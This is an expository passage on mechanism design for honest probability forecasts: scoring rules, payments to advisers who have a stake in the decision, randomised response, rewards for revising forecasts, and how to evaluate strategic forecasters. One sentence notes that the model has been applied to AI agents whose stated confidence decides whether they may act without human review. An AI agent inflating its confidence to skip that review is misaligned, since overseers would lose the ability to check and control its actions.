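Researchers can also avoid the problem by paying for predictions, since nobody can look up the answer and the researcher doesn't know it either. In April 2020, Allcott and colleagues asked Americans to predict the month's confirmed cases of COVID-19. Democrats expected more than Republicans did, and payment for accuracy did not narrow the gap, though it greatly narrowed the gap in predictions of Trump's approval rating for his handling of the pandemic. The political scientist Matthew Graham later used the same design for economic predictions after a Trump election win and found no evidence of expressive responding, according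 to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. These experiments are the closest match to asking for forecasts, and they suggest that partisans often sincerely expect different things.

*Partisan Expressive Responding* (Graham, 2026) reanalysed 44 studies from 25 articles. On average, attempts in these studies to reduce expressive responding narrowed partisan differences by about a quarter, from 19% of the answer scale to 14%. Paying for correct answers narrowed the differences by about a third, less than in most of the 2015 experiments. If either cheerleading or congenial inference were the main explanation, strong partisans and better-educated people should have responded most, but Graham found no evidence that they did.

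Malka and Adelman argue that paying for correct answers narrows partisan gaps less on the most divisive subjects. In one of Peterson and Iyengar's experiments, partisan gaps on subjects such as climate change and voter fraud averaged 32 points. The gaps fell by 9 points when a correct answer earned 25 cents and by 6 points when it earned $1. If loyalty explained most of the gap, more people should have given up the partisan answer for the larger payment.

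Stakes seem to matter more on milder questions. Robbett and Matthews paid all their respondents for correct answers, but some earned the money only if a majority of their group answered correctly. The partisan gap was about 13 points in these groups, compared with 5 among people paid for their own answers alone. A person in a group can enjoy giving a loyal answer, since it probably won't affect what she earns, but she also has less reason to think hard, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

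Some principals may prefer the unpaid answers. Bullock's team found that these were more closely related to how people voted, and Malka and Adelman take this to suggest that loyalty drives both the answers and the votes. They also cite an experiment by Bisgaard in which partisans accepted unwelcome economic news but changed their minds about whether the president was responsible for it. A pollster predicting votes might learn more from the unpaid answers, but an economist who wants to know what people think the unemployment rate is would still have reason to pay for accuracy.

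### Taking away the audience

The party could hide the volunteer's answer from her friends instead of paying her to risk their disapproval. An anonymous survey gives the party each person's probability without the name. The party can still pay for accuracy if an outsider keeps the list of names and sends out the money. In a small team, though, colleagues may guess who wrote the gloomy answer.

Anonymity makes answers more honest only if respondents are worried about what other people think. Prior's respondents answered online, with no interviewer, and still favoured their own party. Graham and Huber (2022), in *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, let people choose whether to answer extra questions, and 64% chose to answer them. The share was nearly 80% among those who expected questions about party politics or political rumours. They concluded that expressive responding comes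 more from private satisfaction than from a wish to be heard. Malka and Adelman reply that some people may have been curious about the questions, and that enjoying a question doesn't make the answer insincere.

An anonymous survey also requires trust in whoever runs it. Randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965 in a slightly different form, protects people even if the organiser records their names. Suppose the party asks 1,000 volunteers whether they expect their candidate to lose. Each volunteer tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can hold a "yes" against a volunteer, because the coin may have landed heads.

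About 500 volunteers will say "yes" because their coins landed heads. If 650 say "yes" altogether, the other 150 came from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, so about 30% of volunteers expect to lose. The party learns much less about any one volunteer. The chance that someone who said "yes" expects to lose is about 46%, because the 650 include all of the roughly 300 who expect to lose and about 350 others whose coins landed heads.

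This protection makes the estimate less precise. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the estimate of 30% would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. With the coin, the standard error is 3.0 points, and the party would need about 4,300 volunteers to bring it back down to 1.4. The method also depends on people following the instructions. If a tenth of those who tossed heads were unwilling to say "yes", there would be 50 fewer "yes" answers, and the party would estimate that only 20% expected to lose.

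A similar method can recover an average probability. Each volunteer draws a random whole number from 1 to 100, adds it to her percentage and reports only the total. The party subtracts 50.5, the average draw, from the average total to get the group's average belief. It learns very little about most individuals, though an unusually high or low total narrows the range of percentages that a volunteer could have started with.

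List experiments hide each person's answer in a count. Half the volunteers see four unrelated statements and say how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "our candidate will lose". If the average counts are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of the volunteers agree with the extra statement. None of the list experiments that Graham reanalysed produced evidence of expressive responding. They may have been too imprecise to detect it, but we would also expect this result if most partisans answer to please themselves.

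If people answer out of loyalty, it may help to give them another way to show it. Researchers can ask respondents whether they support the president before asking about unemployment, and still get an answer from each person. In Graham's reanalysis, such questions narrowed partisan differences by only about 2% of the scale on average, and the results varied widely. The questions seem to work best when they match what people wanted to say.

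The party could also ask each volunteer what share of her colleagues expect it to lose. She can answer without admitting her own doubts, but the party learns only her guess about the group, which may be wrong. Suppose 30% privately expect defeat but only 10% have said so. If the volunteers judge their colleagues by what they say aloud, their average estimate will be 10%, however honestly they answer. If they assume that others think as they do, their estimates will partly reflect their own beliefs, but the party won't know how much.

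Questions about other people can also reveal what the group wants to hear. Connors asked Americans to answer questions about fraud in the 2020 election as a member of their party would to impress fellow supporters, or to disappoint them. Respondents expected answers that suited their party to impress and the opposite answers to disappoint. The party could use a question like this to learn which answers its volunteers feel pressure to give, but not how many of them believe those answers.

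## Paying an interested agent to tell the truth

An adviser who cares what a board decides may shade her forecast to influence the decision. A party can keep a volunteer's answer from her friends so that she doesn't shade it for them, but the board has to see its adviser's forecast. It therefore has to change what it pays her for the forecast.

The simplest change is to pay more for accuracy. If her outside benefit rises steadily, by b units between a report of 0 and a report of 1, her best report under the quadratic payment is, as before,

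r = p + b/(2k).

With p = 0.6 and b = 20, raising k from 100 to 1,000 lowers her report from 0.70 to 0.61, but no finite payment brings it to 0.6. Other smooth scoring rules also leave some distortion at any finite payment. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) show in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that for small stakes the distortion is the slope of the outside benefit divided by the curvature of the scoring rule at the agent's belief. The quadratic rule has a curvature of 2k everywhere, but the logarithmic rule curves most sharply near 0 and 1, so under it a given benefit shifts near-certain forecasts less than forecasts near 0.5.

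Raising k also exposes the adviser to more risk. An honest report of 0.6 earns her 20 units more after success than after failure when k = 100, and 200 units more when k = 1,000. The board can recover the average cost by charging her a fixed fee, but the fee doesn't reduce this difference.

If the board knows that b is 20, a cheaper remedy is to subtract 20r from her pay. This cancels the outside benefit and leaves only the quadratic payment, so she reports 0.6 at any value of k. If b is actually 30, the subtraction leaves a benefit of 10r, and with k = 100 she reports 0.65. A board that does not know b may still be able to recover p by varying k and observing how her report changes.

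### Taking back the gain from a decision

Many decisions change only when a probability estimate crosses a threshold. In Boutilier's running example, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain before deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the town park or a private banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets some satisfaction or a small kickback if the mayor books the hall.

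Suppose the mayor books the hall whenever the reported chance of rain is at least 70%, and a booking is worth 4 units to the forecaster. With k = 100, a forecaster who believes the chance is 60% loses an expected 1 unit by reporting 70% but gains 4 from the booking. Forecasters with any belief between 50% and 70% have the same incentive to report 70%.

Under Boutilier's compensation rule, the mayor pays the forecaster the quadratic score and deducts his 4-unit gain whenever she books the hall. The booking then brings him nothing overall, so he does best by reporting what he believes. If the hall were worth more to him on a wet day than on a dry one, she would wait to see the weather and deduct the amount that applied. Boutilier proves that every payment scheme that makes honesty optimal in this setting is a proper scoring rule minus the agent's own gain from the decision.

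The mayor can publish the scoring rule and promise to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from her choice of venue, without revealing her 70% threshold. If she kept the threshold secret but paid an ordinary score without the deduction, a forecaster with a rough idea of the threshold could still expect to profit from exaggerating.

The deduction may leave him unwilling to take part. Under the quadratic rule with k = 100, an honest forecaster expects at least 75 units, far more than the mayor needs to pay. She can charge him a fixed fee without changing which report is best for him. If the fee is at most 75 units, he never expects to lose by forecasting honestly, even after the deduction for the hall. But if he thinks the mayor would book the hall without any forecast, staying silent is worth 4 units to him, so she can charge no more than 71 if she wants to be sure of his help.

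The mayor would usually have to estimate what each venue was worth to him. If she can place each value within a range 1 unit wide and always deducts the midpoint, each deduction is wrong by at most half a unit, so he can gain at most 1 unit by changing the venue. Moving his report by d costs him 100d², so he will never move it by more than ten percentage points. If the ranges are δ units wide, the limit is √(δ/k), and quadrupling k halves it. The mayor should use the same point in every range, because if she deducted the bottom of one range and the top of another, he might gain up to 2 units.

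These limits also restrict how much misreporting can harm the decision. The forecaster gains from misreporting only if it changes the venue, and that gain outweighs the scoring penalty only when his belief is within ten points of 70%. In that range, the mayor is nearly indifferent between the venues. If the wrong venue loses her an expected 0.5 units for each point between his belief and her threshold, her expected loss is at most 5 units. Boutilier therefore suggests scoring rules that punish misreporting most heavily around the thresholds where a wrong decision would do a lot of harm. He also advises choosing experts who have little at stake, or who want what the principal wants.

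### Why asking only for the forecast fails

Now suppose the booking is worth either 4 or 6 units to the forecaster, and the mayor cannot tell which. If she deducts 4 and it is worth 6, he still gains 2 from a booking and will exaggerate the chance of rain when his belief is just under 70%. If she deducts 6 and it is worth 4, he loses 2 from a booking and will understate the chance of rain when his belief is just over 70%. If she deducts 5, he has a reason to lie in either case, because a booking leaves him with a net gain or loss of 1.

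Cowgill (2026) proves in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* that if the same two stakes are possible at every belief and the agent reports only a forecast, no payment can make exact honesty optimal unless the decision does not depend on the forecast.

The agent in Cowgill's model is a division manager who would gain or lose if her division expanded. She alone knows her stake, θ, and the chance, p, that demand will be high. After she reports r, the firm expands the division with probability x(r). The firm pays her one amount if demand turns out high and another if it turns out low. The proof compares a manager with a low stake to one with a high stake.

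1. For any given report, a manager's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against her belief. The slope of the line is the payment after high demand minus the payment after low demand. Her stake adds θx(r), which moves the line up or down without tilting it.
2. If honesty is always best, then at each belief p the highest line available to her is the one for the report r = p. Her honest payoff therefore traces a curve along the tops of these lines, and the slope of the curve at p is the difference between the two payments for a report of p.
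3. The firm cannot tell the managers apart, so it offers both the same payments. Their curves have the same slope at every belief, which means that the vertical gap between them never changes.
4. When the two managers hold the same belief, they make the same report and receive the same payments. Their payoffs differ only in what the expansion is worth to them, so the gap is x(p) times the difference between their stakes.
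5. Since the gap is constant, x(p) must be constant too. The firm expands with the same probability whatever the forecast.

The curves can have corners, where the slope has no single value, but there are too few of these to affect the argument. The result holds however much the firm is willing to pay and however close together the two stakes are. It also covers decisions that the firm makes partly at random. Boutilier had suggested that randomising might make truthful forecasts possible when the principal was unsure of the expert's stake. The theorem rules this out for exactly truthful forecasts, but not for approximately honest ones, such as forecasts that are always within ten percentage points of what the expert believes.

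### Asking for the stake as well

The firm can get around the theorem by asking the manager to report both her forecast and her stake. In Cowgill's main example, an expansion earns the firm 1 unit if demand is high and loses it 1 unit if demand is low. The manager's stake can be anything from −1 to 1. The firm expands if her reported forecast and stake add up to at least 1. If it expands and demand is low, she pays the firm 1 unit. Otherwise nobody pays anything.

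If the firm expands, the manager gains θ and has a 1 − p chance of having to pay 1 unit. Her expected payoff is therefore θ + p − 1, which is positive exactly when her stake θ and her forecast p add up to more than 1. If she answers honestly, the firm does what she would have chosen under these terms.

For example, a manager with a forecast of 0.6 and a stake of 0.3 has a total of 0.9, so honest answers lead to no expansion. She could get the expansion by claiming a forecast of 0.8. She would gain 0.3 units from it but face a 40% chance of paying 1 unit, leaving her 0.1 units worse off on average.

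Under this contract, she has no reason to lie but little reason to be exact. If reports of 0.6 and 0.65 lead to the same decision, she earns the same from both. A firm that wanted the precise figure could add a small payment for the forecast, set by a quadratic scoring rule. Her true estimate would then have a higher expected payment than any other report. Honesty is already optimal under the rest of the contract, so the added payment would not interfere with it.

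The contract requires payment only after an expansion, so it avoids the problem in decision markets that nobody sees how a rejected option would have turned out. However, the manager must be able to afford the penalty.

### What the firm pays for the truth

The manager with a forecast of 0.6 and a stake of 0.3 would have gained from an expansion, and so would the firm, which expected to earn 0.2. The firm turns the expansion down because it cannot tell which managers have larger stakes, so approving it would mean easing the terms for them too.

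Cowgill also considers much smaller stakes, where 1 unit is $1 million and the manager's stake is between −$5,000 and $5,000. If the firm could see her forecast, it would expand whenever the chance of high demand was above about 50%, give or take half a percentage point depending on her stake. If only she knows the forecast, the firm has to offer her a large bet to get the same decisions. She pays about $502,500 if it expands and demand is low, and receives about $497,500 if it expands and demand is high. Because these two results differ by $1 million, a stake of $5,000 moves the forecast at which she accepts by only half a percentage point.

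The firm has to overpay managers who are already confident. A manager who is certain of high demand collects almost half a million dollars for agreeing to an expansion that she would have accepted for $5,000. The firm cannot offer her less, because she could report a lower forecast and take the bet meant for someone less sure. Averaged over all forecasts, keeping this approval rule costs the firm about $121,280 in extra payments.

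A smaller bet raises the firm's expected profit from about $126,000 to $240,663. In this bet, she pays about $26,500 after low demand or receives about $25,200 after high demand. The extra payments fall to about $3,950. A stake of $5,000 now moves the forecast at which she accepts by almost ten points, so the firm makes more bad decisions, but these reduce its profit by only about $2,900.

If the firm knew the manager's stake, it could charge her that amount for an expansion, much as the mayor does with the forecaster. She would then have nothing to gain from lying, and the firm could expect a profit of about $250,000. Not knowing her stake, which never exceeds $5,000, therefore costs the firm about $9,300. Cowgill proves that this cost shrinks more slowly than the stakes. Once stakes are small, dividing their range by eight divides the cost by only about four. The calculations assume that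 the firm knows how common each combination of stake and forecast is, which real firms would have to estimate.

Even an honest report can lead to the wrong decision. Under the smaller bet, a manager who sees a 55% chance of high demand and would lose $5,000 from an expansion truthfully says so. The firm then rejects a project it expected to earn $100,000 from. It could approve the project in her case, but only by offering terms that would cost it more in other cases.

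### Accepting inflated reports and raising the bar

Dishonest reports can also lead to the right decisions. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, the principal knows what approval is worth to the agent but cannot charge for it or change the existing scoring rule. It can only choose which reports to approve.

Suppose a board wants to approve projects with at least a 60% chance of success. Its advisers receive the quadratic payment, and each values approval at 0.04k, which is 4 units when k = 100. If the board approves every report of 0.6 or more, an adviser who believes the chance is 45% will report 60%, because this lowers her expected payment by 2.25 units and approval is worth 4. The board should instead set its bar where an adviser who believes exactly 60% would lose as much by exaggerating as she would gain from approval. Reporting r lowers her expected payment by 100(r − 0.6)², which reaches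 4 units at r = 0.8, so the board sets its bar at 0.8.

| Adviser's belief | Expected cost of reporting 0.8 | Report if approval is worth 4 | Report if approval is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 12.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 or 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 6.25 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.65 | 2.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | no need | 0.85 | 0.85 |

When approval is worth 4 units, advisers report at least 0.8 if their belief is above 60% and less than 0.8 if it is below. The board therefore approves the same projects it would if it knew the advisers' true beliefs. Under the quadratic rule, the bar is the break-even belief plus the square root of the prize divided by k. The board can set this bar without knowing how many advisers have good projects. Lovén and Tarkoma's results imply that, with these numbers, the board could replace the sharp cut-off with a chance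 of approval that rises steadily from zero at a report of 0.7 to certainty at 0.8, and still select the same projects.

The method fails if approval is worth too much to the adviser. An adviser who believes 60% loses only 16 units by claiming to be certain, so if approval were worth more than that, no bar would keep out everyone below 60%. The board could approve only some of the projects whose advisers claimed certainty. If approval were worth 32 units, approving half of these projects would reduce its expected value to 16. Advisers below 60% would then no longer gain by claiming certainty, but the board would reject half of the good projects.

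The board also has to know the prize. Suppose one adviser secretly values approval at 0.09k, or 9 units. If she believes her project has a 50% chance of success, reporting 0.8 costs her exactly 9 units, so she breaks even by reaching the bar. With any belief above 50%, she would gain by reaching it, and the board would approve projects that it should reject. Raising the bar to 0.9 would prevent this, but an adviser with the ordinary prize of 4 units would then reach it only if she believed her project had at least a 70% chance of success. The board would lose sound projects with chances between 60% and 70%.

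If the board could charge for approval, it could instead set the bar at 0.6 and deduct 4 units from every adviser whose project it approved, as in Boutilier's rule. Advisers would then report honestly. Lovén and Tarkoma show that when a workable bar exists, the charge makes the reports honest but doesn't improve decisions, because the board approves the same projects either way.

Whether the charge is worthwhile depends on who else uses the reported probability. With the bar at 0.8, every adviser whose belief is between 60% and 80% reports 0.8, so nobody can tell which of those beliefs the adviser holds. This does no harm if the board uses the report only to approve the project, but it matters if the finance department also uses the 0.8 to decide how much money to set aside for failure. Lovén and Tarkoma give the example of a triage score that a clinician reads and acts on, and they note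 that averaging many forecasts will not remove an exaggeration they all share. They apply the model to AI agents that report their confidence in an action and need permission to carry it out without human review.

### Limited budgets, many experts and bribes

Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) prove in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* that no choice of payments can rule out manipulation when the principal has a fixed budget, asks only for forecasts and does not know the experts' stakes. This holds even if the principal also changes how it turns reports into decisions. When stakes are small, the unavoidable distortion of the decision grows in proportion to the experts' total stake divided by the budget, and it is larger when the decision is more sensitive to their reports.

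In an example from Wüthrich and colleagues, a city will spend $30 million on flood barriers, plus $1 million for each percentage point in the experts' average estimate of the chance of a severe flood. It consults 20 experts and has $5 million to pay them. Under the proposed payment rule, an expert who reports 90% receives about $124,600 if there is a severe flood and $49,600 if there is not. This equals a quadratic payment with k at about $41,700, plus a sum that her report does not affect.

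Suppose one expert secretly earns a tenth of a cent for every dollar the city spends on barriers. Moving her report from 0 to 1 would add $5 million to that spending and $5,000 to her income, so b is $5,000. By the formula p + b/(2k), she overstates the risk by six percentage points, which adds $300,000 to the spending. If she were the only expert and received the whole budget for paying experts, her payment for accuracy and her influence would both be 20 times as large, so she would still overstate the risk by six points, but this would add $6 million to the spending.

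Consulting more experts therefore reduces manipulation without a larger budget, as long as the added experts have no stakes of their own. If all 20 experts earned the same tenth of a cent, together they would add $6 million, and the city would be no better off than with one.

The proposed rule makes payments most sensitive to a report where the decision is most sensitive to it, which is similar to Boutilier's advice about thresholds. But the rule can't make the effect of manipulation negligible when the decision jumps at a threshold. If the city wanted to spend an extra $100 million as soon as the estimated risk passed some threshold, then for some beliefs manipulation would change the spending by at least $6.25 million, no matter how large the budget or how small the stakes. The board with the 0.8 threshold avoids this problem only because it knows the prize.

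Wüthrich and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion when the stakes come from a bribe. Suppose the experts have no interest in the barriers, but a construction company makes a 5% profit on whatever the city spends and can offer experts a share of the spending. If the city consults one expert, a budget of $100 million is enough to guarantee that bribery is unprofitable. With 20 experts, $5 million is enough, and with 100 experts, $1 million.

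A bribe can be unprofitable because the company has to hand over a share of all the spending, including the $30 million that the city would have spent anyway. With 20 experts and a budget of $5 million, offering one expert a tenth of a cent per dollar spent costs the company at least $30,000. The bribe raises spending by $300,000, on which the company earns only $15,000. The guarantee depends on the bribe being a share of all spending. A company that could reward experts only for spending above some level would pay less for the same influence, and the city might need a larger budget to deter it.

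Spreading the money over more experts also weakens each expert's reason to do the work, as Wüthrich and colleagues acknowledge. With 100 experts and a budget of $1 million, no expert could earn more than $5,000 for a forecast, so an expert would lose little by reporting without studying the flood records.

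## Rewards for changing one's mind

An expert who studies new evidence must also report what it shows, even when it contradicts her earlier forecast. Suppose an analyst told her employer in January that a new factory had an 80% chance of opening by the end of the year. By June she has seen enough delays to lower her estimate to 60%. Her employer has promised to welcome revisions, but it promotes people whose forecasts never needed revising, so she has a reason to keep reporting 80%.

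A reward for revising is credible if it meets four conditions. The employer's promise fails all of them.

1. The employer fixes the rule before she reports. "We welcome revisions" is too vague to be a rule, because she can't work out from it what moving from 80% to 60% will earn her.
2. Someone who does not pay the reward judges the outcome. Otherwise her manager could save money by the way he classified a factory with one working production line.
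3. The employer will actually pay, and soon enough for the money to matter to her. So far she has no contract, and nobody has set any money aside.
4. She does not lose more elsewhere by revising. Here, a revision harms her chance of promotion.

A contract could fix most of this. The employer could offer the quadratic payment with k = 100, ask an outside surveyor to judge whether the factory had opened, and deposit the money with a lawyer. Revising to 60% would raise her expected payment by 4 units. But if promotion is worth 50 units to her, and revising lowers her chance of it by ten percentage points, that is an expected loss of 5 units, and she will stay at 80%. The employer would have to raise k above 125 or stop favouring people who never change their minds.

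If she loses 5 units for every revision, however small, she will revise only when her belief has moved by more than 22 points, and then she will revise all the way to her new belief. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, find that professional inflation forecasters similarly revise rarely but by large amounts. They explain this with a model that combines a fixed cost of revising with strategic concerns. The fixed cost need not be a loss of reputation, since preparing a new forecast also takes time.

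### Why a change of mind looks bad

An employer can have good reason to prefer people who don't revise their estimates. Suppose half of all analysts run tests that are right 90% of the time, and the other half run tests that are right 60% of the time. Each analyst starts from a public probability of 50% and reports a probability after each of two tests. An honest good analyst moves to 90% or 10% after her first test, while an honest poor one moves only to 60% or 40%. A large first move is therefore a sign of good information, so a poor analyst can look good by exaggerating.

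If all the poor analysts exaggerate, the employer learns nothing about ability from the first report and has to judge it from what the analyst reports next. The second test contradicts the first 18% of the time for good analysts and 48% of the time for poor ones, and the honest response to a contradiction is to return to 50%. If every analyst responded honestly, the employer should believe that an analyst who returns to 50% has a 27% chance of being good, and one who doesn't has a 61% chance. An analyst whose tests disagree therefore has a reason to hide the disagreement.

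*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) models a manager who makes investment decisions on a project over time. He exaggerates his information at first, to look like a fast learner, but eventually becomes unwilling to change his investments when he learns something new. *Mind Changes and the Design of Reporting Protocols* (Li, 2005) explains why his behaviour changes. At the start, his reputation doesn't depend on the common estimate, so he loses nothing by moving away from it. Later changes suggest that his own earlier choices were wrong. Halac and Kremer (2016) point out that, for the same reason, a manager may delay quitting a failing project.

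In Li's model, a change of mind can also signal ability if good analysts' information improves faster than poor analysts' does. Suppose a good analyst's first test is right 60% of the time and her second 90%, while a poor analyst's first test is no better than chance and her second only slightly better. The two tests conflict 42% of the time for the good analyst and 50% of the time for the poor one. But the poor analyst trusts her second test less, so she may repeat her first report and gamble that it was right, because being right both times earns the highest wage. Once poor analysts hide more than about a sixth of their conflicting results, someone who changes her mind is more likely to be good than someone who doesn't. Li finds this happens when the employer's decisions depend so heavily on accuracy that wages rise disproportionately with perceived ability.

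The employer could remove the temptation by asking for a single report at the end. According to Li, this works well when the employer needs to know only which outcome is more likely. When the exact probability matters, two reports can be more useful even if the second is sometimes dishonest, because the first contains information that a single final report would leave out. Asking for both reports at the end doesn't help, since the analyst would give her final opinion twice.

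### Experiments with letters and peas

In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) tested whether people value consistency in others and whether those others anticipate this. They showed 64 agents two texts for a minute each and asked how many times the letter "e" appeared in each. The agents knew that the number was the same in both texts, and could earn up to €5 for the accuracy of each estimate. Each of 32 principals then chose one of two agents for a similar third task, knowing only how far apart each agent's two estimates had been. The principal earned up to €10 if the chosen agent was accurate, and the chosen agent received €10.

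Three-quarters of the principals chose the more consistent agent. An agent whose estimates differed by five or less had about a 70% chance of being chosen, while one whose estimates differed by more than 30 had about a 22% chance. The agents seem to have expected this. Their two estimates differed by 17.3 on average, compared with 53.8 for 72 people who did the same tasks with no principal watching.

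Falk and Zimmermann found that, among people with no principal, the more consistent ones were also more accurate, so consistency was a reasonable sign of skill. Among the agents competing for the prize, they found no significant relation between consistency and accuracy. With only 64 agents, they could have missed a weak relation, but the prize seems to have removed most of the information about skill that made consistency worth rewarding.

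People also resist revising their estimates when no job depends on it. In a second experiment, Falk and Zimmermann asked 54 people to estimate the number of peas in a bowl of 3,000 and paid them for accuracy. Before giving a final answer, everyone learned that an earlier group's average estimate had been 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth. By then, 28 people had already written down an estimate, which the experimenter had recorded, while the other 26 had only looked at the bowl.

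Those who had written something down made less use of the new information. About 28% of them, compared with 54% of the others, gave a final answer within 300 peas of the earlier group's average, and their answers were on average 512 peas further from the truth. The groups were small, so the size of this effect is uncertain. In a later article, *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) attribute the effect to an internal desire to act consistently. If they are right, some analysts will still be reluctant to revise their forecasts after an employer stops penalising revisions, and asking for an early forecast may make the later one worse.

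Explaining a revision can make it less damaging. Falk and Zimmermann note that holding to an old view is no sign of strength when everybody knows that circumstances have changed, which may be why politicians work so hard to explain their changes of mind. If the factory's builder has gone bankrupt, the analyst can give that as her reason. Her revision is harder to explain if she has only reread the January evidence and thinks she misjudged it.

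### Paying for improvement

An employer that wants revisions might try to pay for them directly, with a bonus for improving on the first forecast. If the agent's first report is r₁, her last is r₂, and she believes p when she makes the last one, a bonus based on the quadratic rule has an expected value of

k[(p − r₁)² − (p − r₂)²].

An agent who believes 60% throughout and reports it both times earns nothing. If she reports 20% first and 60% later, she expects to earn k × 0.4², which is 16 units when k = 100. She could expect 36 units by starting at zero, though 20% might arouse less suspicion. Even if the employer keeps every promise in the contract, it will have relied on a false forecast for months.

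Paying for the accuracy of the first report as well helps only if that payment is larger than the bonus. If the two have the same k, the first report's effects on them cancel out, so the agent earns the same whatever she says at the start.

A better method is to score the forecast in effect on each day and average the scores. Suppose the first report stands for four months and the second for six. The second column of figures in the table gives the agent's expected payment under this rule. The third applies the same weights to her improvement over the employer's chosen baseline of 50%. In every row, the agent's final belief is 60% and k = 100.

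| Reports | Bonus for improving on her own first report | Average score over time | Average improvement over the employer's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 60% | 0 | 76 | 1 |
| 20%, then 60% | 16 | 69.6 | −5.4 |
| 20%, then 20% | 0 | 60 | −15 |

Under both of the better rules, an agent loses 6.4 units by giving a false initial estimate. An agent who sincerely started at 20% and now believes 60% still gains 9.6 units by revising.

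Scoring over time also rewards promptness. Over a ten-month period, the analyst with the factory forecast loses 0.4 units for each month she delays moving from 80% to 60%. But a revision in the last month gains her only 0.4 units, so even slight harm to her reputation could deter her from making it. The employer can give more weight to the months just before it must decide, as long as it sets the weights in advance.

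The weights also must not depend on the outcome. Suppose the factory will either open after 50 days or fail to open within 100, and the employer averages the daily scores up to when the question is settled. A forecast on the first day then counts twice as much if the factory opens, so an analyst who believes the probability is 60% does best by reporting 75%. Dividing the total score by 100 in both cases removes this incentive.

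Paying a forecaster for how much she improves on an outside baseline, such as the share of similar factories that opened on time, keeps her honest because she can't change the baseline. It gives her no more reason to revise, since subtracting the baseline's score lowers her payment by the same amount whatever she reports. The employer avoids paying large sums for easy forecasts. Her payment can be negative, though, so she needs a salary from which the employer can deduct it. If the baseline is a colleague's earlier forecast, the two could agree that the colleague will make a bad forecast and then share the gains.

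### Choosing a forecaster by one prediction

Some principals cannot pay for accuracy and can only decide whom to hire. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) describes a politician who may run for president in the next election and wants a forecaster to judge her chances. She follows one forecaster's predictions through the current election, sees who wins, and then decides whether to hire him. He may be good or poor, and he wants the job either way. Hiring a good forecaster benefits her as much as hiring a poor one harms her, so she wants a good forecaster's chance of being hired to exceed a poor one's by as much as possible.

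Suppose half of forecasters are good. Each week the forecaster conducts a private poll, which points to the eventual winner 90% of the time if he is good and 60% if he is poor. If the politician could see three of his polls, she would hire him only if all three had pointed to the winner. Good forecasters achieve this 73% of the time and poor ones 22%, a gap of 51 percentage points. Two correct polls out of three would count against him, because poor forecasters get that result more often than good ones do.

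But the politician sees only what he tells her. If she requires three correct reports, he will report his first poll and then repeat it, whatever the later polls show. He gets the job if the first poll was right, and the gap falls to 30 points. Deb and colleagues prove that if she decides by a fixed rule without randomness, she can do no better than judge one prediction made at a well-chosen time.

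1. Any series of reports must lead to one of four results. He is hired whoever wins, he is never hired, he is hired only if candidate A wins, or he is hired only if candidate B wins.
2. If some series got him the job whoever won, every forecaster would send it, and the politician would learn nothing. If some series ruled him out whoever won, nobody would send it while another offered a chance.
3. Every series that remains is a bet on A or on B. He chooses the candidate he thinks more likely to win. The politician cannot also reward him for having steady polls, because he could report steady polls whatever he had found.
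4. She might let some forecasters change their bets later than others, depending on what they had reported earlier. Anyone who could benefit from more time would then send the reports that gave it to him. To keep early reports honest, she needs the same deadline for everyone.
5. Her only remaining choice is the deadline.

The latest deadline is not usually the best. Deb and colleagues compare choosing a deadline to setting the time limit for an exam with one hard true-or-false question. Everyone guesses if the limit is too short, and everyone finds the answer if it is too long. In the polling example above, the best deadline is after the third poll.

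| Polls before the prediction | Good forecaster is right | Poor forecaster is right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 30.0 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 64.8% | 32.4 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 68.3% | 30.9 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 71.0% | 28.7 |
| 101 | almost 100% | about 98% | about 2 |

Even the best deadline gives a weak test. Of the forecasters who pass it, 40% are poor, compared with 50% before the test.

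The politician's promise to follow this rule is unusually credible, because she will want to keep it even if she hasn't bound herself in advance. If she ignores every report except the one after the third poll, the forecaster has no reason to put any information in the others, so she loses nothing by ignoring them. Once the result is known, a forecaster who predicted it correctly is more likely to be good, so she wants to hire him.

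The theorem allows for many levels of ability and almost any kind of private information, but it only applies to events with two possible outcomes. With three outcomes, a series of reports can help. In one of Deb and colleagues' examples, good forecasters quickly learn that one outcome will not happen, while poor forecasters get only hints about which outcome will occur. Under the best fixed rule, everyone must rule out one outcome early and choose between the other two later.

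The theorem also excludes payments, which could completely separate good forecasters from poor ones. The politician could require anyone who wanted the job to accept a bet on his first poll, winning 11 units if the poll was right and losing 99 if it was wrong. A good forecaster would break even on average and a poor one would lose 33 units, so if the job was worth 30, only good forecasters would apply. This requires that good forecasters can afford the loss and don't mind the risk.

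Hiring partly by lottery also improves the test, by rewarding people who are right early. The politician could let the forecaster choose when to predict. If he is right, he is sure to get the job if he predicted after the second poll, but has only a five-in-six chance if he waited for the third. Forecasters whose first two polls agree have no reason to wait. Good forecasters' first two polls agree more often, and the gap rises from 32.4 points to 34.5. But Deb, Pai and Said (2017) point out in the working paper that preceded the article that committing to a random hiring rule is hard in practice, and that others must be able to verify that the draw was fair.

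These results are a reason not to choose forecasters by how their updates look, such as whether they have few reversals or smooth revisions. Such patterns, and statistical tests of revisions, may indicate ability when nobody is rewarded for them, as in the letter-counting tasks with no principal. However, the theorem concerns a single event. If the politician judged one prediction for each of 20 unrelated elections, using the best deadline each time, a good forecaster would average 19.4 correct and a poor one 13.0.

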